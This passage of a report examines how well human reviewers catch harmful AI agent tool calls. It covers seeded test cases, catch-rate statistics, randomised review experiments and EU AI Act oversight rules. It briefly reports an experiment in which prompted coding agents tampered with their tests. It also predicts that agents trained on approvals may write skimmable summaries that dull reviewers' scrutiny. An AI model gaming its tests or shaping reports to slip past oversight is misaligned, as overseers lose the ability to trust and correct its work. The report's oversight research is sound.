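The best measured improvement in a related job comes from structure. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with a commercial security centre to write down how a junior analyst should investigate an alert. The process has 13 steps in four stages:

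1. Check whether the alert is relevant, including how specific and how old the rule behind it is.
2. Look at the alert's history and at other alerts around the same time.
3. Examine the logs, the network traffic and the behaviour of the affected machine.
4. Look for evidence of a particular attack and of its success.

Ten junior analysts, five using the process and five working without it, each judged 80 alerts. The alerts came from a real customer's network, into which the researchers had injected recorded traffic from known attacks. A senior analyst supplied reference answers for 50 of the 200 alerts, and two junior analysts from each group judged each of those 50.

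| Correct judgements | Without the process | With the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts worth escalating | 29 of 44 (66%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Other alerts | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All reference alerts | 82 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

The whole gain came from alerts that deserved attention. Analysts without the process tended to dismiss an alert on a single fact. One dismissed a genuine threat because the connection contained fewer than 50 packets of data, a limit the centre used for an unrelated kind of attack. With the process, an analyst who believed one type of alert was "never interesting" still checked the surrounding alerts and escalated it.

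The result is promising but tentative. Kersten and colleagues did not assign the analysts at random. The first five recruits got the process and extra training, and the next five did not. The analyst who helped design the process also seems to have set the reference answers, which could favour people trained in the same way of thinking. With only five people in each group, one or two weak analysts could strongly affect the result. Scores ranged from 70% to 90% without the process and from 90% to 95% with it.

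The researchers also did not measure how much time the process took. In a shorter version for held calls, reviewers might check whether the user's request covers the action, what the agent did just before, who or what the call would affect, and whether anyone could undo it. If this added two minutes to each of 208 calls a day, the company would need about seven more hours of reviewing daily.

### Breaks, rotation and second reviewers

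*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shared shifts for long-running work. Breaks have a legal precedent in European Union aviation rules, which say that airport screeners should not normally look at X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without spending at least 10 minutes away from them. However, the rule doesn't establish how breaks affect accuracy, and people read images and commands differently. No study has yet established how long someone can review agents' calls before their accuracy falls.

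Reviewers can also lose skills they no longer practise, and rest does not restore them. The position paper draws on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. The paper argues that agents now have this effect on the people who oversee them, and proposes that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. At the example company, someone who reviews payments could spend one day a month processing invoices by hand. This would leave less time for the queue, and the effect on catch rates is unknown.

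A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two people miss different things. If each catches a share *c* of harmful calls and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

(1 − *c*)² + *r* × *c* × (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 75%, raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 increases that share from 6% to 16%. If *r* is 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. Two people who see the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake, so the second reviewer could start from the log instead of the summary and should not see the first reviewer's answer.

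Double review takes twice the time and produces more wrong denials. If either person can stop a call and each wrongly denies 10% of harmless ones, the pair would deny up to 19%. Reviewing a random sample of approved calls a second time takes less time and shows how often the first reviewer was wrong to approve, although it cannot stop a call that has already run.

### Testing with planted cases

Airports have long tested screeners while they work. Threat Image Projection is software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags or misses the threat, the software reveals that it was artificial. The airport gets a record of how many threats each screener finds, and screeners get feedback they almost never get from real work.

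A seeded test applies the same idea to an approval queue. The queue's operators could run one like this:

1. Start with a harmful call from an earlier incident or an authorised attack exercise, and adapt it to a task that an agent is really doing.
2. Prepare matching log entries, files and lineage, so that a reviewer who investigates finds consistent evidence.
3. Disconnect the call from the real tool, so that it cannot run even if the reviewer approves it or the test software fails.
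4. Place it in the queue at a random time, on the same screen as other calls.
5. Record the decision, the time it took and which evidence the reviewer opened.
6. Tell the reviewer soon afterwards that it was a test, and show what gave the danger away.

Each harmful test case should have a harmless version, such as the auditors' email without the second sheet, so that the tests also measure how often reviewers deny harmless actions. Operators have to replace the cases regularly, because reviewers will learn to recognise a file name or an address that appears only in tests.

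Small numbers of tests give vague answers. To estimate a catch rate to within *m* percentage points either way, at 95% confidence and in the least favourable case, a team needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (*m*/100)²

Estimating the miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 tests, or 48 working days at two tests a day across the whole team. A team that catches 30 out of 30 harmful calls could still have a true miss rate near 10%, because reviewers who miss one in ten would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. To detect a drop in the catch rate from 75% early in a shift to 60% late in it, the team would need about 150 tests in each period.

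### Distortion and fairness

Tests make harmful-looking calls more common, which changes the conditions being measured. Two tests a day would raise the share of such calls in the example queue from 8 in 208 (3.8%) to 10 in 210 (4.8%), which should matter little. Twenty a day would raise it to 12%. If reviewers, like the people searching for tools, miss more when targets are rare, the catch rate measured with twenty tests would overestimate the rate in a queue without tests.

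A company that ran twenty tests every day would benefit from that distortion, since reviewers would also be more alert to real harmful calls. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses afterwards. At $4 a review, twenty tests cost $80 a day, far less than one harmful call that costs $20,000. But the extra cases would tire the reviewers, who might get better at spotting tests without getting better at spotting real harmful calls.

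Tests are also workplace surveillance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers may reuse the data to judge staff, and that once a measure becomes a target, people will work towards it. Individual scores are mostly noise at first. If five reviewers each had a true catch rate of 75% and took 20 tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by more than 20 points through luck alone. Someone who caught 15 of 20 could have a true rate from about 53% to 89%.

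Staff should therefore know that tests exist, what the company records and how it will use the results. The paper suggests that a missed case should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Punishing misses instead will probably cause more wrong denials, because denying a doubtful call is the safest choice for the reviewer. Productivity targets push reviewers towards approval, and the paper recommends removing those that reward volume.

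### Measures to track

An approval rate depends on which calls the gate holds as well as on how the reviewers judge them. Suppose the company's reviewers deny 75% of harmful calls and 5% of harmless ones. With 8 harmful and 200 harmless calls in the queue, they approve 92%. If a better gate reduces the harmless calls to 40, they approve 83%, although their judgement has not changed. A manager who watched only the approval rate might conclude that the reviewers had become stricter.

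| Measure | Where it comes from | A common misreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate | Seeded harmful cases | Easy or familiar tests make it look too high. |
| Share of harmless calls denied | Harmless twins, and a second review of real denials | Appeals alone undercount it. |
| Decision time | Time from opening a call to answering | Faster may mean careless or experienced. |
| Change over a shift | Tests at random points in each shift | Different people may work early and late. |

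Catch rate and wrong denials have to be read together. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines them into a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(share of harmless calls denied)

Here *z* converts a share into its point on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a team catches 75% of harmful calls and wrongly denies 10% of harmless ones in January, then catches 60% and wrongly denies 5% in June. Its *d′* is 1.96 in January and 1.90 in June. The reviewers can still tell harmful calls from harmless ones almost as well, but they have become more reluctant to deny. Better explanations would not address that reluctance, so the manager should check whether harmful calls have become rarer, whether reviewers feel pressure to keep work moving, and whether earlier denials drew complaints.

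Decision time is most useful when considered alongside what the calls contain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who spend no longer on complicated calls than on simple ones. It also suggests recording whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. These signals don't require planted cases, but none of them proves that a reviewer made a mistake. For example, in the ledger study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers decided faster with the ledger than with the log and did no worse. Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for these measures because better displays can raise it even when their answers are wrong.

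### Finding out whether review changes anything

A high catch rate does not prove that review improves outcomes. An agent may cause the same damage another way after a denial, or a reviewer may stop a call that the target system would have rejected anyway. Comparing reviewed calls with unreviewed ones doesn't measure the effect of review, because the gate holds riskier calls, which would end badly more often even if review helped.

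Assigning review at random removes this bias. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, tossed a virtual coin before each tool call, or each batch that an agent proposed together. Half went to a reviewer and half ran directly. For any type of call, such as order cancellations, a simple estimate of the effect of review is then

effect = (1/*N*) × Σ [*A* × *Y*/*e* − (1 − *A*) × *Y*/(1 − *e*)]

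*N* is the number of calls of that type, *A* is 1 for a reviewed call and 0 otherwise, *Y* is the result of the whole task, and *e* is the chance that a call is reviewed, here one half. The formula compares task results after reviewed and unreviewed calls. Sawarni and colleagues add predictions of each task's result, which make the estimate more precise without introducing bias.

This is the effect of reviewing one call while coin flips still decide whether later calls are reviewed. It differs from the effect of a rule such as "review every cancellation", because one review changes what the agent does next and which calls it proposes later. The researchers estimate the effects of such rules separately, using a statistical model of how the effects of successive reviews combine. They checked the model by running nine rules directly. Both methods found a benefit for all nine, and their margins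 of error overlapped for every rule.

In these experiments, the model GPT-6 Luna reviewed calls and could approve a call, replace it or ask the customer a question. In one test, agents handled orders for a simulated shop. Review raised the success rate of an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano. It clearly helped with cancellations and item changes, but its effect on payment changes was uncertain. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls had almost no effect on average, though reviewing look-ups of account details helped.

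In a simulated phone environment, reviewing GPT-5 nano's tool calls about time and calculations raised its score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls to one tool that builds timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Finding such differences could save a company much of its review effort, but the researchers examined 49 groups in this environment without correcting for multiple comparisons. If review had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance.

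The method can also show when agents are most vulnerable. In a third experiment, the researchers randomly gave a coding agent notes that encouraged it to tamper with its tests. The notes increased violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. A gate might therefore hold more calls from an agent that is running out of attempts.

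None of this measures human review. A model does not tire over a shift, and the first two experiments measured task success rather than harm prevented. Applying the design to people is also risky, because half the calls would run without review. In the example queue, a company would need about 880 calls, or just over four days, to show reliably that reviewers with a 75% catch rate reduce harm. About 17 harmful calls would run unreviewed in that time.

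The company should therefore randomise whether a call gets reviewed only where it can undo the effects, for example in staged files. For other calls, it can randomly assign one reviewer or two, or one of two versions of the screen. Every call still gets a review, and the company learns whether a second reviewer or a different screen changes the outcome.

### What happens when the gate learns from approvals

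A company may try to improve the gate by using its record of reviewers' decisions. For example, if reviewers have approved the same kind of call fifty times, the company can add an exception so that they no longer have to review it. Security centres have done this for years, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* shows how it can go wrong.

The study examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Its maintainers add exclusions to rules that raise too many false alarms. In 8,234 revisions, they added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

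Each exclusion can be reasonable by itself. One rule detects programs that read the memory where Windows keeps passwords. After a false alarm, a maintainer added one more Windows program to the rule's list of exceptions and changed nothing else in the file. The rule then stopped raising alerts for that program. About 31% of the narrowing came from lengthening an existing list like this, and such changes are easy to overlook.

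The study suggests that exclusions last because people reconsider a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes that alert. Most withdrawals came within a year. Exclusions lasted about as long whether or not the rule was the only protection against a technique. But that comparison is weak, because only 71 exclusions were on rules that were the only protection, and just eight of those were withdrawn.

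SigmaHQ is a shared collection of rules, so a team in a working security centre that tunes rules for one network may behave differently. The counts also come from software that compares versions of the rules. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 83% of the exclusions the software had identified were correct.

An exception's conditions matter more than the number of exceptions. The researchers found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the path-based exclusions they examined just by choosing a file name. At the example company, an exception for any attachment called `Q3-sales.xlsx` would have the same weakness, because an agent can give that name to a customer list. An exception tied to the auditors' verified account and to a file without customer data is much harder to misuse. The researchers recommend starting any clean-up with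 exclusions that are both broad and easy to satisfy.

A company can check whether reviewers would still approve excepted calls by sending a small random share of them back to the queue. If reviewers start to deny them, the company should re-examine the exception. It should also give more weight to approvals from people who have recently done well on seeded tests, since repeated approvals can come from fatigue.

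Training agents on approvals carries a similar risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that if developers count approvals as successes, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then look less closely, and their approvals would become worse training data. This is only a prediction, but it is a good reason to check approvals independently before training on them.

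### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union is also beginning to address reviewers' attention in law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

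These duties depend on what a system is for, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but the agent that emails sales figures to the auditors would not, so Article 14 would not require anyone to review that email.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a change to the law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

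Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require seeded tests. A provider could supply a stop button, a clear display and a training course, and reviewers could still approve most harmful calls. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticizes governance frameworks more generally for describing what overseers must be able to do but including little about whether they realistically can. A company that wants to show its oversight is effective will need its own measurements, and the postponement gives it time to collect the 96 or more test results needed for even a rough estimate.
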